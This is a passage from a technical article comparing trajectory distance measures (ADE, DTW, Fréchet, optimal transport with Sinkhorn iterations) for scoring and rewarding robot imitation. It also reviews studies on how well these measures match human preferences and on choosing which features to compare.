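The reversed run visited exactly the right places, so its distance in the Hausdorff column is 0, but every measure that respects order ranks it last. DTW and Fréchet also give the delayed run a distance of 0, which is right if the delay doesn't matter. But when computed on positions alone, they don't penalize a run for going too fast either, apart from the small gaps that arise when the recorded points don't line up.

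DTW's ranking of the offset and stalled runs is harder to accept. The offset run visited all three points in order, missing each by 0.3, and scored 1.8. The stalled run never reached the last point and scored 1. DTW adds up the gap at every pair, so each of the offset run's six moments adds 0.3. The stalled run has a gap in only one pair, which matches the expert's 2 with the run's 1, and it could stay at 1 for another hour without raising its score.

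This result depends on how densely the reference covers each stage. If the expert's record had been (0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2), the stalled run would have had to match two 2s and would have scored 2, while the offset run would still have scored 1.8, reversing the order. Under DTW, leaving out a stage adds to the distance roughly the number of moments the expert spent there times how far away the run stayed. Many tasks end with a quick step, such as pressing a button or letting go of a cup, and leaving it out adds little even if it was the purpose of the task. This weakness is more serious when DTW is a reward for training robot arms, because a learner can discover that stopping early increases its reward.

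The Fréchet distance ranks the offset run ahead of the stalled run, but it ties the stalled run with the slip run. Both score 1, even though the slip run was 1 away from where it should have been for only a single step and then finished the job, while the stalled run ended 1 away and never finished. The score depends only on the largest gap, not on how long the gap lasted or whether the run recovered, so a run that both slipped and stalled would also score 1. The Fréchet distance is therefore also sensitive to sensor noise, since one position reading that is wrong by 10 meters can determine the distance for the whole drive.

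ADE is the only one of the three that ranks both failed runs below all the complete ones. It does so partly because the pace chosen for the reference suited the runs, and one more step of delay would have broken this ranking.

### Normalized DTW and what people chose

The best direct evidence that an ordered distance can match people's preferences comes from robots that follow spoken or written directions through a building. Ilharco, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *General Evaluation for Instruction Conditioned Navigation using Dynamic Time Warping*, turned DTW into a score between 0 and 1, called *normalized DTW* (nDTW):

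nDTW = exp( −DTW(R, Q) / (|R| · d) ).

Here |R| is the number of points in the reference, and a run counts as successful if it ends within distance d of the goal. A perfect run scores 1. They also defined *success-weighted DTW* (SDTW), which equals nDTW for successful runs and 0 for all others.

In the line example with d set to 0.5, the slip and stalled runs both have an nDTW of 0.51 and the offset run has 0.30. SDTW keeps the slip and offset scores the same and lowers the stalled run's score to 0, so the stalled run no longer ranks above the offset run. But this depends on d. At a d of 1, the stalled run ends just close enough to the goal to pass the success test, and it again scores higher than the offset run, 0.72 to 0.55. The success test also depends only on where the run ends, so a run that went straight from 0 to 2 without stopping at 1 would pass.

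To test whether nDTW matched people's preferences, Ilharco and colleagues generated random paths through a slightly irregular grid of 15 by 15 points. Each question showed a reference path and five alternatives. Raters imagined that they had instructed a robot to take the reference path, then ranked the alternatives by how much they would prefer the robot to take each one. Nine raters ranked 505 sets.

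For each set, the researchers checked whether nDTW or a rival measure correlated better with the rater's ranking, and dropped the ties. In the 265 sets used for nDTW, these were some of the results:

| Rival measure | How it works | Sets where nDTW did better | Sets where the rival did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation error | Distance between the two end points | 254 | 9 |
| Path length | Length of the run | 242 | 17 |
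| Maximum deviation | Largest distance from a point on the run to the reference | 253 | 12 |
| Coverage weighted by length score (CLS) | How much of the reference the run passed near, adjusted for its length | 162 | 46 |

Navigation error is final displacement error under another name, so the first row is strong evidence against judging a route by where it ends. CLS came closest to nDTW. It ignores order, so it gives a route around a loop the same score in either direction. It still did better than nDTW in 46 sets and tied in 57, so nDTW was strictly better in about 61 percent of the sets. Across the other 240 sets, SDTW also did better than each of four measures based on success. It did better than the popular *success weighted by path length* (SPL) in 219 sets and worse in 17.

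These counts show only which measure followed people's rankings more closely, not how closely. The study also left out Fréchet distance and ADE, so it can't show whether adding up the gaps matches preference better than taking the largest one.

The researchers told raters that the blue path was the instruction, and nothing in the grid made one path safer than another, so the raters were judging only how close each path was to the blue one. This is good evidence for nDTW when a robot has to follow a described route, but little evidence about whether passengers would prefer a car that stays close to a logged drive. Human ratings of driving plans test ADE on that harder problem.

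Ilharco and colleagues also trained simulated robots with gains in nDTW as a reward and compared them with robots rewarded for approaching the goal. On long, winding routes, the two groups had similar success rates (28.5 and 28.7 percent), but the first followed the routes a little better, with an average nDTW of 30.4 percent against 26.9. No raters judged the trained robots' paths. An older measure, which counts exact matches between individual moves, worked much worse as a grade, giving 16.5 percent to robots that wandered at random and less than 10 to the trained robots.

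Both DTW scores are now standard in this field but are rarely the main result. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) lists them among nine common metrics, but charts the field's progress by success rate and SPL. It gives 3 meters as the usual success distance. If nDTW uses that threshold, a robot whose DTW distance averages 3 meters per reference point still scores 0.37, even though a point 3 meters away indoors can be in the next room.

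In *Constrained Style Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Task Optimality*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2025) normalize DTW differently, scoring imitation as 1 minus the ratio of DTW to a constant, with a minimum of 0. The constant is 20 for a robot arm and 100 for walking robots, so their scores aren't directly comparable. They also trained a humanoid to walk on stairs and stepping stones using motion recorded on flat ground. When imitation made up half of the reward, the humanoid scored high on imitation but failed on this terrain.

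### Treating Fréchet distance as a sign of preference

*Learning Depth Vision-Based Personalized Robot Navigation From Dynamic Demonstrations in Virtual Reality* (De Heuvel, Corral and colleagues, 2022) uses the Fréchet distance explicitly to measure how well a robot reflects a person's preferences. Wearing a headset, the person stands or walks in a virtual room and draws on the floor the path the robot should take around them. A small wheeled robot then learns from these drawings.

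A drawing is a better source of preferences than a driving log because it shows what people want the robot to do, not what they would do themselves. People can also step aside and watch the robot follow the drawing.

The robot often had to start or finish somewhere other than where the drawing did, so a plain Fréchet distance would mostly have measured the mismatch at the ends. De Heuvel and colleagues therefore compare growing portions of the robot's path with the best-matching portion of the drawing. They look for the point where the distance begins to climb steadily and report the Fréchet distance up to that point. This distance needs to be read together with the point's location, because a robot that followed the drawing for two meters and then ignored it could score very well.

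Their main controller, which learned from the drawings and tracked the person's position, had the smallest distance. The paper identifies the controller trained without drawings as the worst in its text, but a different one in a figure caption. The researchers recorded the drawings themselves, in nine scenes with about three drawings each, and nobody rated the robot's final behavior. The experiment shows that the robot learned to follow the drawings, but we still have to assume that people would be happier with smaller distances. An earlier user study by the same group did find that people were comfortable with a controller trained this way.

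Imbert, Anquetil and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-of-experts for handwriting trajectory reconstruction from IMU sensors*, reconstruct handwriting from motion sensors in a pen. They report that the Fréchet distance fits visual perception better than DTW or the point-by-point distance, and they use it as their only metric. Their evidence is three examples that they judged themselves. For the letters "f" and "e", they preferred the version with better loops, which also had the lower Fréchet distance. For the word "hinder", they considered two versions equally good because one had better letters and the other had a better slant. The two versions had similar Fréchet distances, but their DTW values weren't close.

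A plausible reason is that a missing loop is one large local error, which sets the maximum but can be negligible in a sum over a long word. Still, three examples judged by the people who built the system do little more than suggest a hypothesis.

*Learning from Demonstration with Implicit Nonlinear Dynamics Models* (Fagan and Ramamoorthy, 2024) also uses the Fréchet distance for handwriting, but only to compare the shape of each character. It measures smoothness separately, and it compares the pen's speed with the demonstrator's after aligning the two in time.

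### "Fréchet" scores for images and video

Papers on generated images and video often report a Fréchet Inception Distance or Fréchet Video Distance. Neither compares curves, and a low value doesn't mean a generated video follows an expert's movements.

To compute them, researchers run a large set of real images or clips and a large set of generated ones through a neural network, which turns each item into a list of numbers. They summarize each set by its mean μ and its covariance matrix Σ, which records how the numbers vary together, and then compute

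‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½ ).

This is a squared distance between two bell-shaped distributions, named after Fréchet for historical reasons. It does not align clips or pair each one with its own reference. A system that produced exactly the right set of robot videos but attached each one to the wrong instruction would therefore get a perfect score of 0.

### Choosing and setting up an ordered distance

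ADE is the right choice when timing matters and both recordings share a clock, as in traffic. It is best to report it for the trajectory the system would execute and to separate errors along the road from errors across it. FDE is a useful addition but shouldn't be the only measure if people care about the route.

DTW suits tasks where step order matters and pace mostly doesn't, such as following directions or assembling something. Because it can give an unfinished run a good score, it needs a separate check that the run reached every required stage. If extreme delays are unacceptable, a warping window will rule them out.

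Fréchet distance fits tasks where a single large deviation from the reference ruins the run, such as moving a tool through a narrow gap. Sensor glitches have to be removed first, and the time spent far from the reference should be reported with the score. Hausdorff distance is suitable only when order doesn't matter, as when a robot mows a lawn.

Computing several of these distances takes little work, and comparing them is informative. A run with a large ADE and a small DTW distance probably followed the reference path with different timing. A run with a small average gap and a large Fréchet distance probably strayed from the reference briefly, and someone should look at that moment.

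Raw DTW also needs normalizing, because it grows with the number of samples. Recording the offset run at twice the rate would double its DTW from 1.8 to 3.6. Dividing by the number of samples in the reference, as nDTW does, corrects for this only if the reference's sampling rate doubles too. Otherwise, with d at 0.5, the faster recording would lower the offset run's nDTW from 0.30 to 0.09, although the robot did the same thing. Resampling both recordings to a common spacing avoids the problem.

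Sakoe and Chiba used another correction, counting diagonal steps in the table twice and dividing the total by the sum of the two lengths. This gives the offset run 0.30 at either sampling rate, but the stalled run gets 0.11, so the two runs are still in the wrong order.

The original form of DTW assumes that both recordings begin and end at matching moments. Rabiner, Rosenberg and Levinson (1978), in *Considerations in Dynamic Time Warping Algorithms for Discrete Word Recognition*, describe this assumption as hard to satisfy in practice. A robot's log, for example, may start before the robot moves and continue after it has finished. A common remedy is to let the alignment skip the start or end of a recording, but it matters which recording can be skipped in this way.

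The DTW table for the stalled run shows why. If the alignment may stop early in the reference, the distance is the smallest value in the last column, which holds 5, 0 and 1. The stalled run gets a 0 because the part of the task it never did no longer counts. If the alignment may stop early only in the run, the distance is the smallest value in the bottom row, which is still 1. In many jobs we can safely ignore extra movement after the task is done, but we usually can't ignore the end of the expert's demonstration.

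## Optimal transport: comparing what was visited rather than when

Displacement error, DTW and the Fréchet distance all match moments in time order, but optimal transport ignores the order. It spreads one unit of weight evenly over the moments of each recording, so each step in a six-step run gets a weight of 1/6. It then finds the way to move the run's weight to where the expert's weight lies with the least work, which depends on how much weight moves and how far, as in reshaping a pile of sand. The result depends only on what share of the time each recording spent in each place.

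### The coupling matrix

A table called a *coupling matrix*, Γ, describes how the weight moves. Its entry Γ_ij is the amount that goes from moment i of the run to moment j of the reference. If the run has T moments and the reference has N, a permitted coupling has no negative entries and meets two constraints:

- Each row adds up to 1/T, so all the weight at each moment of the run goes somewhere.
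- Each column adds up to 1/N, so every moment of the reference receives its full share.

The cost of a coupling is the weight moved times the distance it moves, and the transport distance is the lowest cost that any permitted coupling achieves:

W = min over Γ of Σ Γ_ij · c(x_i, r_j),

where c is the ground cost. If c is an ordinary distance, W satisfies the triangle inequality, which DTW doesn't.

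In the line example, the stalled run went to 1 at step 2 and stayed there. This is one of its cheapest couplings with the reference (0, 1, 2):

| Moment of the run | To the expert's 0 | To the expert's 1 | To the expert's 2 | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1, at 0 | 5/30 | 0 | 0 | 5/30 |
| Each of steps 2 to 6, at 1 | 1/30 | 2/30 | 2/30 | 5/30 |
| Column total, all six steps | 10/30 | 10/30 | 10/30 | 1 |

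For each of the last five steps, 3/30 of the weight moves one unit, so the distance is 15/30, or 0.5. A third of that comes from leaving 0 too early, and the rest from never reaching 2.

*An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025) explains that when positions lie on a line, we can get an optimal coupling without solving for it, by sorting the positions in both recordings and pairing them in that order. The sorted delayed run is 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, and the sorted reference, with each point listed twice, is 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2. Two of the six pairs differ by 1, so the distance is 2/6.

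| Run | Transport distance | ADE | Source of the transport distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| On pace | 0 | 0 | None |
| Delayed | 0.33 | 0.33 | Too long at 0, too short at 2 |
| Offset | 0.3 | 0.3 | Every position is 0.3 off |
| Slip | 0.33 | 0.33 | One step at −1 that should have been at 1 |
| Stalled | 0.5 | 0.5 | Too short at 0, no time at 2 |
| Reversed | 0 | 1.33 | None |

The reversed run scores as a perfect copy because it spends two steps at each point, which matches the expert's share of time there. Shuffling a run's steps never changes its score, so smaller ordering errors aren't penalized either. In *Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give the example of an expert who stays in one place for two moments and then moves to another. A robot that moves there and comes straight back has a distance of zero from the expert.

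Optimal transport ignores order, but it still compares the share of time the robot and the expert spend in each place. The delayed run therefore has a distance of 0.33, even though it visited everything in the right order. A robot that skips the expert's long pause before picking up the stick also gets a worse score, as with pairing by elapsed time. Leaving out a quick final step may increase the distance very little, as with DTW.

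When two recordings have equal length, pairing them by clock time is one of the permitted couplings, so the transport distance cannot exceed ADE. In this example, it equals ADE on five runs and differs only on the reversed run, where ADE was right. But transport needs no shared clock, and recording the offset run at twice the rate leaves its distance at 0.3. Unlike DTW, it also ranks the offset run ahead of the stalled run. Order is also sometimes irrelevant. If two robots walk on the spot with the same gait but half a stride out of step, the ADE between them may be large although their transport distance is close to zero.

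### Sinkhorn iterations and the regularization strength

Finding the cheapest coupling exactly is a linear programming problem, and the time it takes grows a little faster than the cube of the number of moments. Cuturi (2013), in *Sinkhorn Distances*, made it much faster by adding a term that favors spreading the weight out. The problem becomes

min over Γ of Σ Γ_ij · c_ij − ε · H(Γ), with H(Γ) = −Σ Γ_ij · log Γ_ij.

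H is the *entropy* of the coupling, which is high when the weight is spread over many entries. The regularization strength ε sets how much that counts against the cost of moving the weight. Setting the derivative of this problem to zero, with the row and column constraints included, shows that the solution must have the form

Γ_ij = u_i · K_ij · v_j, with K_ij = exp(−c_ij/ε).

K is a table of closeness, with 1 for identical moments and values near 0 for distant ones. The remaining unknowns are one multiplier per row and one per column. *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) describes how Sinkhorn's algorithm finds them:

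1. Set every v_j to 1.
2. Choose each u_i so that row i adds up to 1/T, that is, u_i = (1/T) / Σ_j K_ij v_j.
3. Choose each v_j so that column j adds up to 1/N, that is, v_j = (1/N) / Σ_i K_ij u_i.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the rows and columns both have the right totals.

For the stalled run with ε at 1, the first row step leaves the three columns with totals of 0.29, 0.52 and 0.19, when each should be 0.33. The column step therefore multiplies them by 1.16, 0.64 and 1.74. This changes the row totals from 0.167 to 0.181 for the first row and 0.164 for each of the others. Further rounds shrink these errors. Each round takes time proportional to the number of entries in the table and consists of simple multiplications that a graphics processor can do in parallel.

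The choice of ε can change which run wins. These are the transport costs of the regularized couplings for two of the runs:

| ε | On pace | Stalled |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Very large | 0.89 | 0.72 |

With a very large ε, each moment of the run has its weight spread evenly over the whole reference, so each moment's cost is its average distance to everything the expert did. The point 1 has the lowest average distance because it is in the middle, so a robot that stalls there scores better than one that copies the expert perfectly.

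The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) recommends choosing ε on the same scale as typical ground costs. A much smaller ε makes the iterations slower and numerically fragile, while a much larger one hides the differences between places. On the line, where typical ground costs are about 1, an ε of 1 puts the perfect run 0.42 away from its own reference. When Cuturi used the distance to classify handwritten digits, the best ε was usually about a ninth of the median ground cost, which would make this error negligible on the line.

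A corrected version, the *Sinkhorn divergence*, subtracts half of each recording's regularized distance to itself, so a perfect match scores 0 again. But Zhu and colleagues report that researchers widely use the uncorrected distance. Scoring the reference against itself is an easy way to check whether ε is too large.

### From a coupling to a reward for each step

A reinforcement learner needs to know which steps were good, and the coupling provides a way to divide the distance among them. The reward for step t is minus the cost of moving that step's weight:

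reward_t = −Σ_j Γ_tj · c(x_t, r_j).

The rewards for a run add up to minus its transport cost. In the coupling above, the stalled run earns 0 at step 1 and −0.1 at each later step. The robot therefore gets the same reward for step 2, when it made progress by reaching 1, as for each of steps 3 to 6, when it did nothing.

The reward for being in a place also depends on the rest of the run. Standing at 1 earns 0 in the on-pace run and −0.1 in the stalled run. Papagiannis and Li (2020), in *Imitation learning with Sinkhorn Distances*, point out that the same action in the same state can earn very different rewards in different runs, and that this can make learning harder. Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the reward for an action in a given state is fixed. The reward is also unavailable until the run is over, because the coupling is computed from the whole run.

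Even for one run, the distance doesn't always determine the rewards. Another coupling for the stalled run sends step 2 to the expert's 0, steps 3 and 4 to 1, and steps 5 and 6 to 2. It gives the same distance of 0.5, but steps 2, 5 and 6 receive −0.17 each and the others receive 0. A small positive ε breaks such ties by selecting a coupling close to the most evenly spread of those with the minimum distance, which is the one in the table. This makes the rewards reproducible, but doesn't ensure that the right steps get credit.

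### Putting the order back

One way to restore order is to treat time as another coordinate. If moving weight by one step in time costs β, the ground cost becomes

c = |x_i − r_j| + β · |i − j|,

with each reference point again repeated so that both recordings have six steps. The reversed run's distance then rises from 0 to 0.27 when β is 0.1, to 0.67 when β is 0.25, and to 1.33 when β is 1. At 0.1 it still scores better than the offset run. Someone has to decide how many meters a second is worth, and the right value may differ from one part of a task to another.

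Fu and colleagues proposed *TemporalOT*, which uses a band instead. Weight can move only between moments whose step numbers differ by at most k, so every entry of the coupling outside a band of width k around the diagonal is zero. A band of width 0 gives ADE, and a band as wide as the recording gives ordinary transport. In the line example, the reversed run scores 1.33 with a width of 0, 1 or 2, 0.67 with a width of 3, and 0 with a width of 4 or more. Fu and colleagues used a width of 10 for tasks of 125 or 175 steps.

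TemporalOT also changes the ground cost. It compares short windows of consecutive frames, three in most of the paper's experiments, and averages the differences. This helps when a single frame is ambiguous. For example, a frame showing an open gripper above a block could come just before a grasp or just after a release.

Optimal transport still penalizes the delayed run when a time coordinate or a band is added. For recordings of equal length, both changes give a distance between ordinary transport and ADE, which already agree on every run except the reversed one. If people don't mind the delay, DTW is still the better choice.

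The band also assumes that the robot moves at about the expert's speed. Fu and colleagues tested this by speeding up the demonstration, keeping only every second, third or fourth frame. On a task where a robot arm puts a basketball through a hoop, success fell from 94 percent at the original speed to 92, 77 and 44 percent. They attribute the drop to information lost with the missing frames, but the mismatch in speed could also explain it.

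Zhu and colleagues describe a third approach, in which Chang and colleagues apply transport to pairs of consecutive states instead of single states. The reversed run's step from 2 to 1 then has no exact match, because the expert only moved upward. If the distance between two pairs is the sum of their two position gaps, the run's distance is 0.8. However, pairs capture only local order. A robot that travels from a depot to A and back, and to B and back, produces the same pairs whichever it visits first.

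### What a small transport distance guarantees

If the true reward is the sum of r(x) over moments, where x is the state at each moment, and r changes by at most L per unit of ground cost, then the average rewards of a run and the reference differ by at most L times their transport distance. The proof is short and uses both constraints on the coupling.

Take any permitted coupling. Its rows add up to 1/T, so the run's average reward equals Σ Γ_ij · r(x_i). Its columns add up to 1/N, so the reference's average reward equals Σ Γ_ij · r(r_j). Subtracting one from the other gives

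|average for the run − average for the reference| = |Σ Γ_ij · (r(x_i) − r(r_j))| ≤ L · Σ Γ_ij · c(x_i, r_j).

The optimal coupling makes the right-hand side equal to L · W. If the ground cost is a true distance, a theorem called *Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality* proves that this bound is the best possible, because some reward with slope L reaches it exactly. For the delayed run, that reward is the position. The expert's average position is 1 and the run's is 0.67, so the gap is 0.33, the same as the distance. For the stalled run, the reward is 1 at both ends of the line and 0 in the middle.

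The inequality holds for any permitted coupling, so the cost of a banded or regularized coupling also gives a valid bound, though a looser one. The bound is on average reward, so the total rewards of two runs of different lengths can still be far apart. Like Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, it only limits how large the loss can be, which doesn't justify ranking two imperfect runs.

The assumption about L rules out sudden changes in reward. A car 1 centimeter from a wall and a car touching it are almost the same distance from any reference, but their rewards differ greatly, so L would have to be very large. With image features, L can be infinite if the network gives the same features to two frames that differ in something people care about, such as whether the gripper is holding the block.

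The bound fails for rewards that depend on order or history. Suppose the robot earns 1 for each step at 2, but only if it has already visited 0 and then 1. The on-pace run earns 2 and the reversed run earns nothing. The distance between them is 0, so L · 0 is less than the reward difference of 2 for every L. A passenger's comfort also depends on order or history, because constant lane changes and harsh braking show up only across several consecutive positions.

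Putting the relevant history into the state solves this problem. If the state includes speed and acceleration as well as position, a reward for gentle braking is again a sum over moments. The same is true of the reward for visiting 0, 1 and 2 if the state also includes how many stages the robot has completed in order. The ground cost then has to include these quantities, and someone must know in advance which parts of the history people care about.

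### Whether the coupling is worth computing

Optimal transport became popular in imitation learning because it measures how far the learner's states are from the expert's, even when the two have no states in common, as may happen early in training. Older methods compared how likely the learner and the expert were to be in each state, which gives almost no guidance when there is no overlap.

Papagiannis and Li turned Sinkhorn couplings into rewards, using a ground cost that they trained along with the robot's controller. In *Watch and Match* (2022), Haldar, Mathur and colleagues combined such rewards with direct copying of the expert's actions. Their method, ROT, averaged 90 percent success on 14 real tasks with one demonstration each. In 2023, Luo and colleagues used couplings to add rewards to existing recordings that had none, so that standard offline methods could train on them without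 new trials.

*Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations* (Dong, Omori and Ross, 2025) examines which parts of these methods are necessary. It compares ordinary transport and TemporalOT with two simpler rules. *Min-Dist* rewards each step by its distance to the nearest moment in the whole demonstration. *Seg-Match* divides the demonstration into as many consecutive segments as the run has steps, then compares each step with the nearest moment in its own segment. When the recordings are equally long, Seg-Match pairs each step with the demonstration's moment at the same time step, so it is ADE with a different ground cost.

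The comparison covered 32 benchmarks. In 23, learners trained offline on recorded data with a single demonstration. In the other nine, which were simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, they learned by trial and error with two demonstrations. The table gives the total score for each group. These scores measure task performance, not what people thought of the behavior. IQL and ReBRAC are offline learning algorithms.

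| Benchmarks | Transport | TemporalOT | Seg-Match | Min-Dist | True task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running, 9 datasets, IQL | 662 | 695 | 709 | 679 | 709 |
| Robot hand, 8 datasets, IQL | 137 | 140 | 134 | 129 | 148 |
| Mazes, 6 datasets, IQL | 385 | 383 | 384 | 404 | 390 |
| Walking and running, 9 datasets, tuned ReBRAC | 752 | 759 | 759 | 758 | 796 |
| Meta-World, 9 tasks, trial and error | 392 | 450 | 413 | 0 | 188 |

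In offline experiments, computing a coupling brought no consistent benefit. Min-Dist beat ordinary transport in the mazes and in both walking and running tests. When ReBRAC was tuned separately for each rule, all four rules scored within 1 percent of one another. With default settings, however, Seg-Match scored 2 on one dataset where the other rules scored between 47 and 50.

Order mattered more when there were more demonstrations. Dong and colleagues scored each run against up to 20 demonstrations and kept the rewards from the one that gave the highest total. The two rules that ignore order got worse as demonstrations were added, while TemporalOT and Seg-Match did not. With more demonstrations to choose from, a run has more chances to resemble the wrong stage of one of them.

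In the trial-and-error tasks, TemporalOT averaged 50 percent success, Seg-Match 46 percent and ordinary transport 44 percent. Smoothing Seg-Match's rewards over time raised its average to 49 percent. Even without smoothing, Seg-Match beat ordinary transport on all nine tasks, but mostly by a point or two, less than the variation between training runs. Fu and colleagues had reported a much larger advantage for TemporalOT on the same nine tasks, 61 percent against 36 for the better of two versions of ordinary transport.

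Min-Dist never succeeded in these tasks. Dong and colleagues conclude that learning by trial and error needs temporal structure and that the measure of closeness is secondary. Their results only partly support this, because ordinary transport also lacks temporal structure, yet it succeeded 44 percent of the time.

These two rules differ in the column constraint. On the line, a robot that never leaves 0 has a perfect Min-Dist score, since the expert was at 0 too. Its transport distance is 1, because the expert's time at 1 and 2 also has to receive weight. A robot that learns by trial and error can discover that standing still scores well under Min-Dist. This loophole may matter less offline, because the recordings already contain runs that make progress and the learners stay close to them.

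Any rule for trial-and-error training must therefore make a run account for the whole demonstration. The column constraint does this but ignores order, while Seg-Match takes order into account and doesn't require solving for a coupling. Seg-Match is a sensible rule to try first when the robot and the expert move at similar speeds, since its computing time grows only linearly with the length of the run.

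## Choosing which features to compare, with evidence from robot manipulation

Every distance described so far starts from a table of ground costs, so if those costs leave out something people care about, no alignment can make the distance reflect it.

### A cup and a laptop

Suppose a robot arm has to carry a full cup across a table. The expert moves the cup 40 centimeters in a straight line, and the recording captures five evenly spaced moments. A laptop lies on one side of the line. In one run, the cup swings 20 centimeters toward the laptop for the three middle moments and passes over the keyboard. Most people would prefer another run, in which the cup swings 20 centimeters toward the empty side.

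The two runs are mirror images, so at each moment they are equally far from every point on the expert's path. Their tables of ground costs are therefore identical, and so is every distance computed from them. To separate the runs, we can add 50 centimeters to the ground cost whenever the cup is over the laptop in only one of the two moments being compared.

| Run | Ground cost | ADE | DTW | Fréchet | Transport |
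|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the laptop | Position | 12 | 60 | 20 | 12 |
| Empty side | Position | 12 | 60 | 20 | 12 |
| Over the laptop | Position and laptop | 42 | 210 | 70 | 42 |
| Empty side | Position and laptop | 12 | 60 | 20 | 12 |

With the new ground cost, all four distances rank the runs correctly. But somebody had to know that the laptop mattered and decide that being over it was as bad as being 50 centimeters off course. A good ground cost also has to ignore harmless differences, and the position term still penalizes them. A run that swung 100 centimeters toward the empty side would have an ADE of 60, worse than the run over the laptop, even if nobody minded the detour.

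*SIRL* (Bobu, Liu et al., 2023) uses a similar example to separate features from preferences. On some days you want the robot to keep your mug away from the laptop in case it spills. On others the mug holds only a shot of espresso, and you want it close to the laptop so the rest of the table stays clear. Distance to the laptop matters in both cases, but the distance you prefer changes. A demonstration can supply the preferred distance only if the ground cost includes that feature.

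### What positions, chosen features and images leave out

Many manipulation metrics still compare only positions. *CosmoH2G* (2026), which transfers human hand movements to robot grippers, computes the DTW distance between paths in 3D space and divides it by their length. The similarity score falls from 1 to 0 as this average gap grows from zero to 20 percent of the table's width. On a table one meter wide, both cup runs would score 0.4.

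A hand's position also doesn't show whether the hand is holding anything. *SiMDex* (2026) searches a large collection of human videos for movements that resemble a robot's, using wrist pose and fingertip positions. According to the paper, these features capture motion but not contact forces, the state of the object or the meaning of the interaction.

An early attempt to include more than position came from Sung, Jin and colleagues (2016), in *Robobarista*. They wanted a robot to operate unfamiliar appliances by reusing movements it had seen on similar handles and knobs, and they collected 1,225 demonstrations from 71 non-experts through a website. To compare movements, they used DTW with this ground cost:

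cost = w · (position gap / 7.5 mm + angle gap / 3.75°) · (1 + gripper mismatch).

The gripper mismatch is meant to be 1 when the two grippers are in different states, such as open and holding, and 0 otherwise. The printed formula reverses these values, probably by mistake. The weight w falls as the grippers get farther from the part they are operating. Sung and colleagues divide the total by the number of matched pairs.

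This is a clear improvement on position alone, but multiplying by the gripper term creates a loophole. If a robot follows the expert's path perfectly but never closes its gripper, the position and angle gaps are 0, so the cost is 0. Adding the gripper term instead would have avoided this.

Sung and colleagues counted a movement as correct if its distance was below 10, because surveys of experts suggested that a robot scoring below 10 would very likely accomplish the task. Their model's movements were correct 65.1 percent of the time, compared with 11.2 percent for movements picked at random. The surveys support using a cut-off, but they don't show that the measure ranks movements as people would. A gripper that points the right way but is 7.5 centimeters off throughout scores below 10, although it would miss most knobs. The researchers also trained the model with this distance, so its high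 accuracy may partly reflect how well it learned the measure.

Hand-picked features can fill such gaps once someone has thought of them. The comparison misses anything left off the list, such as the frequent lane changes in Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator. A real robot also needs a way to measure each feature.

*Embeddings*, the lists of numbers that a pretrained vision model computes from video frames, seem to avoid both problems because they require only a camera and nobody has to choose features. But what they capture depends on the model's original training task. The model MVP was trained to fill in hidden parts of video frames, which favors encoding whatever helps rebuild the picture. Temporal cycle-consistency (TCC) trains a model to match corresponding stages of different videos, so its embeddings mostly track progress. Neither task specifically favors encoding whether a cup is over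 a laptop.

### A demonstration-based score that people agreed with

Demonstrations can show which features matter. If every demonstration keeps a peg in line with its hole but the approach varies, the alignment probably matters and the approach probably doesn't. *Shades of Success* (Genua, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) builds a score on this idea and compares it with human ratings of robot arms.

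For each task, they generate 30 successful demonstrations in simulation. They divide the task into stages, such as approaching and grasping, so they can compare runs at the same stage even when their speeds differ. At each stage, they measure where the objects and the gripper are relative to one another, and how much this varies across the demonstrations in each direction, including rotation. A direction counts as constrained if the variation is below 4 millimeters. A run loses points only for deviating in a constrained direction by more than the demonstrations usually did.

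The score runs from 0 to 1, and it is 0 if the objects end in the wrong place. Tilting a can by 45 degrees while carrying it lowered the average score from 0.99 to 0.65. The same tilt lowered the score for a sphere only to 0.92, because the sphere's orientation had varied freely in the demonstrations.

Fifteen people then rated 105 runs of seven simulated tasks on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing which of three control systems had produced each run. The table gives rank correlations with their average ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

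| Measure | All 105 runs | 81 successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Score from demonstrations | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Learned estimate of task progress | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Vision-language model as judge | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Shorter path | Not compared | 0.42 |
| Less jerky movement | Not compared | 0.33 |

The 0.61 figure is more informative than the 0.81 figure, because failed runs are easy to recognize and lower both the score and the ratings. People also found successful runs harder to judge. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, individual raters' agreement fell from 0.82 across all runs to 0.58 among the successful ones.

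The score predicted ratings less well when people seemed to care about how the arm itself moved. For closing a drawer, it correlated with the ratings of successful runs at only 0.22, while low jerk correlated at 0.54. But for inserting a peg, the runs people liked best were neither the shortest nor the smoothest. Each task had only 8 to 14 successful runs, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that no single set of features will suit every task.

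This is good evidence that a distance to demonstrations can track human judgments of manipulation when it compares the right features. It doesn't show how much the choice of features contributed, because Genua and colleagues didn't test ADE, DTW or transport on raw positions. The raters also had written quality criteria, and may have rated differently without them.

The score can also be stricter than people. Of 360 apparently successful demonstrations that people gave by remote control, 13 scored 0 because the object ended slightly out of place. Whether this strictness is a fault depends on how much precision the job needs. Genua and colleagues point out that a sound strategy missing from the demonstrations would also score badly. But demonstrators can deliberately encode a preference. If they always put a can down with its label facing the user, the score will penalize other orientations.

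### Learning the features from people's comparisons

Another way to find the features is to ask people to compare trajectories. Bobu and colleagues show a person three trajectories and ask which two are most similar. They then train a neural network to place those two close together and the third farther away. The person never has to name a feature. If the person pairs two trajectories that look different but both keep the cup away from the laptop, the network has to learn what the two have in common.

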